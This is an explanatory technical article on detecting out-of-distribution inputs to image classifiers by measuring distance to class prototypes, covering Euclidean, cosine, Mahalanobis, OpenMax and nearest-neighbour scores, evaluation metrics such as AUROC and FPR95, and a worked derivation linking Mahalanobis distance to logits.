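# Distance to class prototypes in feature space as a measure of how unfamiliar an input is

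## What does it mean to measure unfamiliarity by distance to a class prototype?

A classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. In use, it also receives inputs that belong to none of them. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. One way to detect such inputs is to take the list of numbers that the network computes for each input just before it picks a class, and treat them as the coordinates of a point in space. Each known class is given a reference point in the same space, called a prototype. The distance from a new input to the nearest prototype can then serve as a score of how unfamiliar the input is, with a larger distance meaning a less familiar input.

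### From an input to a class

A classifier with $K$ classes first turns an input $x$, say the pixels of a photo, into a feature vector $z$ (also called an embedding), which is typically a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers. Its final layer then computes one raw score per class, the logit, as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

$$f_k(x) = w_k \cdot z + b_k$$

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the classifier returns the class with the largest one:

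$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over only the known classes, so the $K$ probabilities always add up to 1, with no share left for "none of these". A network trained on cats and dogs will divide the full 100% between cat and dog when it receives a photo of a fox. This assumes that the classes in the training data are all the classes there are, which Valdenegro-Toro (2026) calls the closed set assumption in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*.

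The fox's probabilities are often not near 50/50, so a user can't rely on them to spot it. The exponential in the softmax turns modest differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier, it gave the top digit an average probability of 91% (*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*).

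### From "nearest" to "near enough"

The simplest prototype for a class is the mean of the feature vectors of its $n_k$ training examples (other methods fix the prototype in advance or learn it during training):

$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in \text{class } k} z_i$$

The nearest-centroid classifier, which is much older than deep learning, classifies inputs using only prototypes. It assigns an input to the class with the closest mean, $\arg\min_k d(z, \mu_k)$, where $d$ is usually the straight-line distance. A common alternative is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures length in units of the data's spread in each direction.

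This classifier is as closed as the softmax one, since some prototype is always the nearest. Bendale and Boult (2014) point out in *Towards Open World Recognition* that turning the distances into probabilities does not help. The usual method applies a softmax to $-\tfrac{1}{2}d(z,\mu_k)$. With two classes and an input at distances 1 and 5 from their prototypes, the nearer class gets a probability of 0.88. If the input is much farther away, at distances 101 and 105, the nearer class still gets 0.88, because the softmax depends only on the difference between the distances.

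The fix is to keep the distance itself and compare it with a fixed threshold $\lambda$:

$$s(x) = \min_k d(z, \mu_k), \qquad \text{flag } x \text{ as unfamiliar if } s(x) \ge \lambda$$

The classifier still picks the class of the nearest prototype, but it gives an answer only if that prototype is near enough. With straight-line distance, this shrinks the region of feature space that counts as known from the whole space to a set of balls around the prototypes.

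Why this should matter is something that Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, put into a formula in 2013. Their example is a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that separates classes with a flat boundary, trained to tell dogs from birds and frogs. Everything on the dogs' side of the boundary gets the label "dog", however far it lies from any dog in the training data, and a raccoon may well end up there. Scheirer and colleagues call the space far from known examples open space. Open-space risk is the share of a class's territory that consists of it:

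$$R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) = \frac{\int_{\mathcal{O}} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

In this formula, $f$ equals 1 wherever the classifier recognises the class and 0 elsewhere, $\mathcal{O}$ is the open space, and $S_o$ is a large ball that contains both the open space and the training examples of the class. A classifier can bring open-space risk to zero by recognising nothing, so Scheirer and colleagues minimise it together with the error on training data.

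The risk grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Suppose the known dogs fill a ball of radius 1 and the detector accepts everything within radius 2. In two dimensions, three quarters of the accepted area is open space. In ten dimensions, 99.9% of the accepted volume is open space, because volume grows with the tenth power of the radius. But real inputs are not spread evenly through feature space, so volume is a crude measure of the chance of an error. Scheirer and colleagues present their formula as only one possible definition of the risk.

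Bendale and Boult proved that if a score falls off with distance from the known data, a threshold on it can make open-space risk as low as one likes, even zero. This is the best formal argument for distance scores, but it has two limits. They note that at the threshold with zero risk, the detector may accept hardly anything beyond its training examples. Their proof also extends the guarantee from feature space to the original inputs only when a linear transformation connects the two, and a deep network is not linear. If the network maps a raccoon right beside the dog prototype, no useful threshold will reject it.

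### Which inputs should score high?

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. This definition is loose enough to cover several tasks. Researchers use the same scores for all of them, but a score that does well on one task may do badly on another.

An open-set recognition system must correctly classify inputs from the known classes and reject inputs from classes absent in training. Yang and colleagues regard OOD detection for classifiers as essentially the same problem, although OOD detection also covers a wider range of learning tasks. The two literatures differ mostly in their tests. Papers on open-set recognition often split one dataset, for instance by training on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 (a standard collection of 60,000 small photos) and using the other four as unknowns.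 Papers on OOD detection usually take the unknowns from a different dataset.

Near-OOD inputs resemble the known classes, and far-OOD inputs plainly do not. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, tests CIFAR-10 classifiers on photos of other everyday objects as near-OOD, and on digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD. ImageNet-1K is a photo collection whose 1,000 classes already span much of the visible world, so the researchers could not separate near from far by meaning. They instead sorted the OOD datasets by how hard they were for detectors, so "near" on ImageNet partly means "hard to detect".

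Sometimes the classes stay the same and only the conditions change, as with fog, a blurred lens, or a drawing where the training data held photographs. This is usually called covariate shift, while the arrival of new classes is called semantic shift. Whether a detector should flag covariate shift depends on how "out-of-distribution" (OOD) is defined, and definitions conflict. Zhang and colleagues hold that a detector should accept a blurry dog because it is still a dog. Valdenegro-Toro counts even a dog of a breed missing from the training set as OOD. Distance to prototypes cannot settle this, because blur and a new species can both move a feature vector away from the known classes, possibly by the same amount.

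Finally, a classifier can make an ordinary mistake by assigning an input from one known class to another. Hendrycks and Gimpel treat detecting such errors as a separate task from OOD detection, though they use the same score for both. The distinction matters especially for distances, because a photo of a dog that the network takes for a cat may lie close to the cat prototype. The small distance is then a reasonable sign that the input is familiar, even though the predicted label is wrong.

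### Scores read from the classifier's output

Some alternatives to distance scores use only the logits, and three of these are standard. Papers differ on whether a high score means familiar or unfamiliar. In the forms below, a higher score always means more unfamiliar.

The oldest is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. With a minus sign in front, it is high when the classifier's top probability is low:

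$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_k p_k(x)$$

This runs into trouble when many classes look alike. A perfectly ordinary photo of a dog may get a low top probability simply because three similar breeds share the total. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, therefore skip the softmax and use the maximum logit:

$$s_{\text{logit}}(x) = -\max_k f_k(x)$$

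They found that these two scores performed almost equally on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are quite distinct, but that the maximum logit did clearly better on a scene dataset with 365 classes.

The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combines all the logits:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

The constant $T$, called the temperature, is normally 1. With $T = 1$, the energy is below the maximum-logit score by at most $\log K$ (about 2.3 for ten classes), so the two often behave alike.

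Two inputs can have the same softmax score but different maximum-logit and energy scores. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives one input logits of 10, 4 and 3, and another input logits of 4, −2 and −3. Every logit of the second input is lower by 6. The softmax cancels a shift common to all logits, so both inputs get a top probability of 0.997. Their maximum-logit scores are −10 and −4, and their energies are close to those values, at −10.003 and −4.003. Liu and colleagues show a similar real case, in which one network gave a CIFAR-10 photo and a picture of a house number top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

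### What the evaluation numbers mean

Comparisons between detectors mostly use two numbers, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random ID input. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

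FPR95 and AUROC can change quite differently. On a CIFAR-10 network, averaged over six OOD datasets, Liu and colleagues cut FPR95 from 51% to 33% by switching from softmax to energy, while AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919. On one of the six, a set of textures, energy had a better FPR95 than softmax but a worse AUROC. The measures can disagree because FPR95 depends on a single threshold, while AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use.

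FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, depends on which group counts as positive. Liu and colleagues count ID inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that a detector flags as OOD when its threshold catches 95% of the OOD inputs. Swapping the groups leaves AUROC unchanged, but FPR95 figures from the two conventions are not comparable.

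Neither metric depends on how common OOD inputs are, but this frequency matters a great deal in use. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the detector has an FPR95 of 35%. The threshold accepts 95% of the 9,900 ID inputs and flags the other 5%.

| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID inputs | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
| OOD inputs | 35 | 65 | 100 |
| All inputs | 9,440 | 560 | 10,000 |

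Of 560 alarms, 65 are correct, or about 12%. If half of the 10,000 inputs had been OOD, 93% of the same detector's alarms would have been correct at the same threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is not ideal when one group far outnumbers the other, so they also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which, unlike AUROC, depends on the proportions of the two groups.

Both assumptions in the example are realistic. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) ran 21 detectors on a strong ImageNet classifier and kept the best one for each of 15 OOD datasets. The best detector's FPR95 ranged from 1.2% on photos of plants to 65% on their own dataset. They built that dataset from the ImageNet validation set, 50,000 images that most researchers treat as purely ID. Annotators confirmed that 655 of these images (1.3%) contain an object from outside the 1,000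 classes.

A better score alone would not make most of the alarms right. Even with an FPR95 of zero, the detector would raise 100 true alarms and the same 495 false ones, so about 17% of its alarms would be right. The false alarms occur because the threshold accepts only 95% of ID inputs. If the detector still caught 65 OOD inputs, the threshold would have to accept 99.3% of ID inputs for half of the alarms to be right, but a threshold that lenient usually misses more OOD inputs.

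## How is a class summarised, and how is the distance computed?

Anyone who has a trained classifier and its training data can add a distance score without changing the network. They run the training inputs through the network once and store a descriptor of each class, which contains everything the score will use about that class. The simplest descriptor is the class mean. Richer ones also record how the class spreads around its mean, which takes more memory and more training examples.

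### The class mean and straight-line distance

With $K$ classes and $d$ features, the detector stores $K$ means of $d$ numbers each. The score is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the input's feature vector $z$ to the nearest class mean $\mu_k$, written $\min_k \|z - \mu_k\|$. Computing it takes about $K \times d$ multiplications per input. For ten classes and 512 features that is 5,120 multiplications, a tiny fraction of the computation the network does to produce the features.

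In an ordinary network, familiar and unfamiliar inputs can lie at similar distances from the class means. *Pursuing Feature Separation based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) gives an average distance of 2.31 for in-distribution inputs and 3.08 for out-of-distribution inputs. With averages this close, the distances for individual inputs in the two groups may overlap a lot.

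Euclidean distance weights differences in all directions equally. It also depends on the length of the feature vectors, so two vectors that point the same way can be far apart. Cosine similarity ignores length, while Mahalanobis distance gives the directions different weights.

### Cosine similarity to the class mean

Ngoc-Hieu, Hung-Quang and colleagues (2023), in *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keep only the angle between an input's features and each class mean. Their method, Class Typical Matching (CTM), stores the same $K$ means. With the sign turned so that a high score means unfamiliar, it is

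$$s_{\text{CTM}}(x) = 1 - \max_k \cos(\mu_k, z), \qquad \cos(\mu_k, z) = \frac{\mu_k \cdot z}{\|\mu_k\|\,\|z\|}$$

Their argument for dropping the length starts from the logit, which they rewrite as

$$f_k(x) = \|w_k\|\,\|z\|\cos(w_k, z) + b_k$$

The feature norm $\|z\|$, the length of the feature vector, is the same for every class, and $\|w_k\|$ and $b_k$ do not depend on the input, so the cosine carries most of the information about the class. But the maximum logit also grows with the feature norm, and Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues observed that OOD inputs can have a large norm, which makes them look familiar.

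On some networks, taking the cosine with the class mean works much better than taking it with the weight vector $w_k$, the choice suggested by the logit formula. Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.891 with the means and 0.750 with the weights on a DenseNet (a common image network) trained on CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10. On a different network trained on CIFAR-10, both versions reached 0.925. The difference matters when reading later comparisons because some, such as *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), use the weight version under the name CTM.

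On the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, picking the class whose mean had the highest cosine similarity to the input's features was 71.7% accurate, compared with 75.1% for the original classifier. A detector can avoid this loss by taking the label from the original classifier and using the cosine similarity only to score how unfamiliar the input is.

If $z$ and $\mu_k$ both have length 1, then $\|z-\mu_k\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(\mu_k, z)$, so CTM ranks inputs exactly as Euclidean distance would after scaling every vector to length 1. However, the accepted region around each mean is an unbounded cone in the original feature space. As Bendale and Boult (2015) point out in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, a vector can make a small angle with the mean and still lie very far from it, so a threshold on the cosine may not limit open-space risk.

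### One covariance for all classes

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, keep the length and measure it in units of the data's own spread. Besides the means, they compute one $d \times d$ covariance matrix from all $N$ training examples:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\sum_{i \in \text{class } k}(z_i-\mu_k)(z_i-\mu_k)^\top$$

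Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries show which features rise and fall together. Each example counts by its deviation from its own class mean, so the matrix describes the spread within classes and leaves out the gaps between them. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

$$s(x) = \min_k\,(z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k)$$

A two-dimensional example shows how much the choice of distance matters. Suppose a class has its mean at $(5,5)$, both features have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Most examples then lie near the diagonal line on which the two features are equal. Input A is at $(7,7)$ and input B at $(6,4)$, so their deviations from the mean are $(2,2)$ and $(1,-1)$. The inverse covariance is

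$$\Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.9\\ -0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

and the squared Mahalanobis distances are $0.8/0.19 \approx 4.2$ for A and $3.8/0.19 = 20$ for B.

| Input | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance | 1 − cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at (7, 7) | 2.83 | 2.05 | 0 |
| B at (6, 4) | 1.41 | 4.47 | 0.02 |

A is the more unfamiliar input by Euclidean distance, but B is by Mahalanobis distance. Each of B's features is only one standard deviation from its mean, but the combination is rare because the two features nearly always move together in this class. The standard deviation is 1.38 along the diagonal and 0.32 across it. Cosine similarity also ranks B as more unfamiliar, but it would give a perfect score to an input at $(500,500)$.

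Mahalanobis distance ranks inputs better if the unfamiliar ones tend to break the correlations found within the known classes. But if the directions with little variance contain mostly noise, dividing by their small standard deviations magnifies that noise.

The Mahalanobis distance takes slightly more computation than the Euclidean distance. One can find a matrix $A$ with $A^\top A = \Sigma^{-1}$, and the Mahalanobis distance then equals $\|A(z-\mu_k)\|$, the Euclidean distance after a linear transformation of the feature space. The detector can transform the means in advance, so each new input takes one multiplication by $A$ and $K$ Euclidean distances.

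Lee and colleagues justify the formula with a statistical model. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and all classes share one covariance, then the class probabilities have the form of a softmax classifier. They infer that the features of a trained softmax classifier might be Gaussian. This is only suggestive, since other distributions lead to the same form. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested the features of each class and rejected the Gaussian assumption at the 5% level. The distance may still rank inputs well when the assumption fails, but one can no longer read it as a probability density.

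The better evidence comes from experiments. Lee and colleagues assigned each test image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance and matched the softmax classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Adding a class takes only a new mean and an update of the covariance. Lee and colleagues trained a network on half of the CIFAR-100 classes and then added the others one at a time. On a measure that combines accuracy on old and new classes, Mahalanobis distance scored 40.0%, against 32.9% for Euclidean distance and 32.7% for a softmax classifier with only its last layer retrained.

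Later variants include normalised and relative Mahalanobis distance. The normalised version, described in *MahaVar* (2026), first scales the features to length 1. The relative version, which Zhang and colleagues include in their benchmark, also uses a background score from one Gaussian fitted to all the data.

### A separate covariance for each class

A shared covariance assumes that all classes have the same shape. One can instead give each class its own matrix, computed from its own $n_k$ examples:

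$$\Sigma_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in \text{class } k}(z_i-\mu_k)(z_i-\mu_k)^\top$$

$$s(x) = \min_k\left[(z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1}(z-\mu_k) + \log\det\Sigma_k\right]$$

The second term comes from the Gaussian density. It offsets the advantage of widely spread classes, which would otherwise seem close to almost everything.

Each class's own covariance matrix has $d(d+1)/2$ separate entries, or 131,328 for 512 features, but CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. Their deviations from the class mean span at most 499 directions, so the class appears to have no spread in at least 13 of the 512 directions. The matrix then has no inverse, and any deviation in those directions would count as infinitely far. Even with slightly more examples than features, the estimated variance in some directions would still be far too small. The shared matrix avoids the problem because it pools all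 50,000 images.

Memory is another obstacle. *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (2019) applies the method to every position in an image, with one covariance per class. The researchers had to add a layer that cuts the number of features from 512 to 32 in order to fit the computation into memory.

### OpenMax: a fitted curve for each class

Bendale and Boult's OpenMax adjusts for differences between classes with only three extra numbers per class. It uses the logits instead of the feature vector.

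For each class, they average the logit vectors of the training examples that the network classified correctly. They then measure how far each of these examples lies from the average, take the 20 largest distances and fit a Weibull distribution to them. This is a curve that statisticians use for extreme values, and here it has a shift $\tau_k$, a scale $\lambda_k$ and a shape $\kappa_k$. It turns a new input's distance $D_k$ into an estimated probability that the input is an outlier for class $k$:

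$$F_k(D_k) = 1 - \exp\left[-\left(\frac{D_k-\tau_k}{\lambda_k}\right)^{\kappa_k}\right] \quad \text{for } D_k > \tau_k$$

For a new input, OpenMax lowers the $\alpha$ largest logits. With $r_k$ as the rank of class $k$ (1 for the largest logit), the new logits are

$$\hat f_k = \omega_k f_k, \qquad \omega_k = 1 - \frac{\alpha - r_k}{\alpha}\,F_k(D_k), \qquad \hat f_0 = \sum_k (1-\omega_k) f_k$$

Whatever the known classes lose goes to an added "unknown" class with index 0. A softmax over all $K+1$ values gives the final probabilities. (The printed algorithm has $1-F_k$ where this formula has $F_k$, which would penalise typical inputs. The form here follows Bendale and Boult's description of the step.)

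The earlier input has logits of 10, 4 and 3 and a top softmax probability of 0.997. With $\alpha = 3$, if the input is typical of all three classes, every $F_k$ is near 0 and the top probability stays at 0.997. If every $F_k$ is 0.95, the logits become 3.67, 2.73 and 3, and the unknown class gets a logit of 7.6. The unknown class then has a probability of 0.96, so OpenMax rejects the input.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, with $\alpha = 10$. They used 50,000 ImageNet images, 15,000 images from classes absent in training, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which look meaningless to people but get confident predictions from the network. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax at its best threshold. Fitting the curve to more than 20 distances made OpenMax reject more unknown images but also more valid ones.

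OpenMax is weakest on near-OOD inputs. An image of an unknown shark species produces much the same pattern of logits as images of known sharks, so Bendale and Boult don't expect OpenMax to reject it. They therefore also reject inputs whose top probability is low.

### Distances at several layers

The full method of Lee and colleagues computes distances at several depths of the network. They had found that earlier layers often separated OOD images better than the final features did. In outline, the method runs as follows:

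1. Run the training images through the network. At the end of each block of layers $\ell$, average each channel's activations over all positions in the image, which leaves one number per channel.
2. Compute the class means $\mu_{\ell,k}$ and a shared covariance $\Sigma_\ell$ for each of these layers.
3. For a new input $x$, find the class $c$ with the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance $M_{\ell,c}(x)$ at each layer.
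4. Shift every pixel by a small step $\varepsilon$ in the direction that reduces this distance: $\hat x = x - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x M_{\ell,c}(x)\right)$.
5. Run $\hat x$ through the network and take the smallest distance at that layer again.
6. Add the results with a weight $\alpha_\ell$ for each layer: $s(x) = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell \min_k M_{\ell,k}(\hat x)$.

The perturbation in step 4 takes the most computation, because it needs an extra backward and forward pass through the network for each layer. It should help if it changes the distances of ID and OOD inputs by different amounts. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports cases in which the perturbation did not help, and attributes success to using the right step size.

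Lee and colleagues computed the means and covariances from training data alone, but they tuned the step size and the layer weights on 1,000 images from each pair of ID and OOD datasets. Before they tested a detector on house numbers, they had therefore tuned it using other images of house numbers. The table shows how much the tuned parts contributed for a ResNet, another standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers. It includes ODIN, an earlier method that perturbs the input to raise its softmax score and whose settings they also tuned on OOD images.

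| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 67.5% | 0.899 |
| ODIN | 13.5% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis distance, final features only | 45.5% | 0.939 |
| … with input perturbation | 7.7% | 0.983 |
| … with several layers | 8.6% | 0.984 |
| … with both | 3.6% | 0.991 |

The plain distance did better than the softmax score but clearly worse than ODIN. The full method did better than ODIN on every pair of datasets, which made it the state of the art in 2018.

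Lee and colleagues also tuned the method without OOD data, using adversarial images instead. These are training images with small pixel changes that push the classifier towards an error. Tuning on them sometimes worked as well as tuning on OOD data. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on photos of scenes, FPR95 was 8.6% either way. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers, FPR95 rose from 8.1% with OOD data to 58.1% with adversarial images, though the softmax score was still worse at 79.7%.

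This reliance on tuning is one reason why most later studies kept only the final features. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) uses them alone because nobody can choose the layer weights properly without OOD examples, and *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) tests only the final features and an equally weighted sum of all layers. *WDiscOOD* (2023) leaves out the perturbation and the combination of layers because each made results worse on large-scale benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues list the single-layer and multi-layer versions as separate methods. The multi-layer version is still used as a baseline, for instance in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), which uses adversarial images in place of OOD data.

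Discarding the earlier layers can make detection worse. On medical images in *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), the multi-layer version had a near-OOD AUROC of 0.918, against 0.632 for the single-layer one. It also flagged images that differed from the training data only in how they were taken (covariate shift), with an AUROC of 0.992 against 0.586. Part of its advantage therefore probably comes from properties such as colour and texture, which earlier layers capture. This sensitivity is desirable only if the detector should flag covariate shift.

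### Prototype Fusion

*Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) combines layers without learned weights, covariances or input perturbation. At each of the network's last three stages, it averages the activations over the image and scales the result to length 1. It then averages these vectors within each class and scales the means to length 1 again. For a new input, it takes the highest cosine similarity to any class mean at each stage, averages the three values and subtracts the average from 1. Because the vectors are scaled before they are averaged within a class, all training examples count equally. Wang and Xiao (2026) note in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* that features in CTM keep their length until after the averaging, so training examples with long feature vectors count for more.

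Gul and colleagues found that 5–10% of the training data is enough for good prototypes. Using three stages worked better than using only the last one on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and equal weights did better than three unequal weightings. Comparing weightings this way requires OOD data, but they then used equal weights in all their main experiments.

The distance improves on the maximum softmax probability mostly for far-OOD inputs. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the distance had an AUROC of 0.955 for detecting house numbers, against 0.729 for the softmax probability. On CIFAR-10 photos, which resemble the training images much more closely, the distance scored 0.745 and the softmax probability 0.756. With a DenseNet, the gap on the same near-OOD test was larger, with the distance at 0.676 and the softmax probability at 0.757.

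Prototype Fusion's results on ImageNet are mixed. Gul and colleagues highlight a gain of 4.4 points in AUROC and a cut of 13.6 points in FPR95, but both figures are relative to the third-placed method in their discussion of one network. On that network, ReAct, a method that clips unusually large activations, reached an AUROC of 0.929, against 0.894 for Prototype Fusion. On a ResNet-50, they write that Prototype Fusion has the best average, but their table shows a higher AUROC for LaREx (0.890 against 0.870).

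Some of the ResNet-50 baselines are also surprisingly weak. The energy score has an average AUROC of 0.503, no better than chance, while Sun and colleagues measured 0.862 for it with the same architecture and four OOD sources. The two groups may have used networks that were trained differently, so the ranking of methods on this ResNet-50 may not carry over to others.

### Storing examples instead of prototypes

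The k-nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues has no prototypes at all. They scale every training feature to length 1 and store it. The score is the distance from the new input's scaled feature vector $\tilde z$ to the $k$-th nearest stored one:

$$s_{k\text{NN}}(x) = \|\tilde z - \tilde z_{(k)}\|$$

If this distance is small, at least $k$ training examples are close to the input, so it is in a region where training data are dense. The score does not use the class labels or require a class to have a particular shape, so a class can be curved or split into several groups. Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

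Scaling feature vectors to length 1 is essential. On an ImageNet network, leaving it out worsened FPR95 by 61 points. ID inputs tend to have longer feature vectors than OOD inputs, so without scaling, the vectors of ID inputs can be far apart even when they point in similar directions.

Storing examples takes far more memory than storing means. The table gives rough figures for ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, 1.3 million training images and 2,048 features. If the search compares the input with every stored vector, each input needs about as many multiplications as there are stored values.

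| Descriptor | Stored values |
|---|---|
| Class means, for Euclidean distance or cosine | 2 million |
| Class means and one shared covariance | 6 million |
| Class means and one covariance per class | 4.2 billion |
| All training features | 2.7 billion |
| A random 1% of training features | 27 million |

With the 1% sample and $k$ reduced to 10, Sun and colleagues got an average FPR95 of 54.3% on ImageNet, compared with 54.7% using all the features. Fast search software kept the full version practical, at 10 milliseconds per image, compared with 7 for the softmax score and 36 for their implementation of Mahalanobis distance.

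On the same ImageNet network, Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 87.4%. Its AUROC was about 0.42 on two sets of scene photos, so more often than not a scene lay closer to a class mean than an ordinary ImageNet test photo did. On CIFAR-10, it beat the k-nearest-neighbour score on house numbers (FPR95 of 9% against 28%) but lost on Places365 scenes (84% against 48%). *COMBOOD* (2026) also finds nearest-neighbour distance faster and more accurate than Mahalanobis distance on final-layer features.

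The advantage need not come from storing examples, however, because the standard Mahalanobis score also differs in using features of their original length. CTM is a better comparison, since it ignores length but keeps only one mean per class. Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues compared all three on DenseNets, averaging over six OOD datasets:

| Score | CIFAR-10: FPR95 | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-100: FPR95 | CIFAR-100: AUROC |
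|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 31.4% | 0.892 | 55.4% | 0.827 |
| k-nearest-neighbour distance | 16.6% | 0.967 | 42.3% | 0.876 |
| CTM | 18.2% | 0.964 | 41.8% | 0.891 |

On ImageNet, they report that CTM's FPR95 is 15.4 points lower than the k-nearest-neighbour score's. Wang and Xiao found smaller differences on the datasets of Zhang and colleagues. The k-nearest-neighbour score's AUROC was about 1 point higher on CIFAR-10, the two were nearly equal on CIFAR-100, and CTM's was about 1 point higher on a 200-class version of ImageNet. On these networks, then, replacing thousands of stored examples with one mean per class (or several, as some later methods do) loses little accuracy once the score ignores the length of the feature vectors.

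## What does the distance record that the classifier's output discards?

Logits and distances come from the same feature vector, but the distance can include information that the classifier's output discards. For idealised classes, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest prototype equals twice the maximum-logit score plus a term that the softmax cancels and the maximum logit lacks.

### From distances to logits

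Suppose that the feature vectors of each class follow a Gaussian distribution around the class mean $\mu_k$, that all classes share one covariance $\Sigma$, and that all are equally common. The probability density of class $k$ at a feature vector $z$ is then

$$p(z \mid k) = C\,e^{-M_k(z)/2}, \qquad M_k(z) = (z-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k)$$

where $M_k$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance and $C$ is the same for every class. Multiplying out the distance gives

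$$M_k(z) = z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z - 2f_k(z), \qquad f_k(z) = \mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}z - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k$$

The function $f_k$ is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is exactly the form of a logit. Its weights are $w_k = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_k$ and its constant is $b_k = -\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k$. With equally common classes, the probability of class $k$ is its density divided by the sum of all the densities:

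$$p_k = \frac{e^{-M_k(z)/2}}{\sum_i e^{-M_i(z)/2}} = \frac{e^{f_k(z)}}{\sum_i e^{f_i(z)}}$$

The term $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ is the same for every class, so it cancels and leaves the softmax. Lee and colleagues used this result to motivate their Mahalanobis score. For the nearest prototype, it means that

$$\min_k M_k(z) = z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z - 2\max_k f_k(z)$$

The first term measures how far $z$ lies from the origin, in units of the spread within classes.

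### Four points

The table uses two features, with $\Sigma$ equal to the identity matrix, and two classes with prototypes at $(2,0)$ and $(-2,0)$. The logits are $2z_1 - 2$ and $-2z_1 - 2$, where $z_1$ is the first feature. In each row, the squared distance is $z \cdot z$ minus twice the maximum logit.

| Point | $z \cdot z$ | Maximum logit | Squared distance to nearest prototype | Top softmax probability |
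|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.9997 |
| (2, 10) | 104 | 2 | 100 | 0.9997 |
| (10, 0) | 100 | 18 | 64 | 1.0000 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0.5 |

If each detector must accept 95% of the inputs from these two classes, the softmax detector rejects any input whose top probability is below about 0.85. The rejected inputs fill a vertical strip, less than one unit wide, midway between the prototypes. Of the four points, only $(0,0)$ is in this strip.

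The distance detector rejects inputs whose squared distance is above about 5.6, so it rejects $(2,10)$ and $(10,0)$. It accepts $(0,0)$, because about 14% of a class's own examples lie farther from their prototype. Whether it accepts the midpoint depends on how far apart the classes are. If the prototypes were at $(4,0)$ and $(-4,0)$, the midpoint would have a squared distance of 16, and both detectors would reject it.

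The maximum logit is no better than softmax here, because both depend only on how far $z_1$ is from zero. By this score, $(2,10)$ is as familiar as the prototype, and $(10,0)$ is more familiar than either, although it is eight standard deviations from the nearest prototype.

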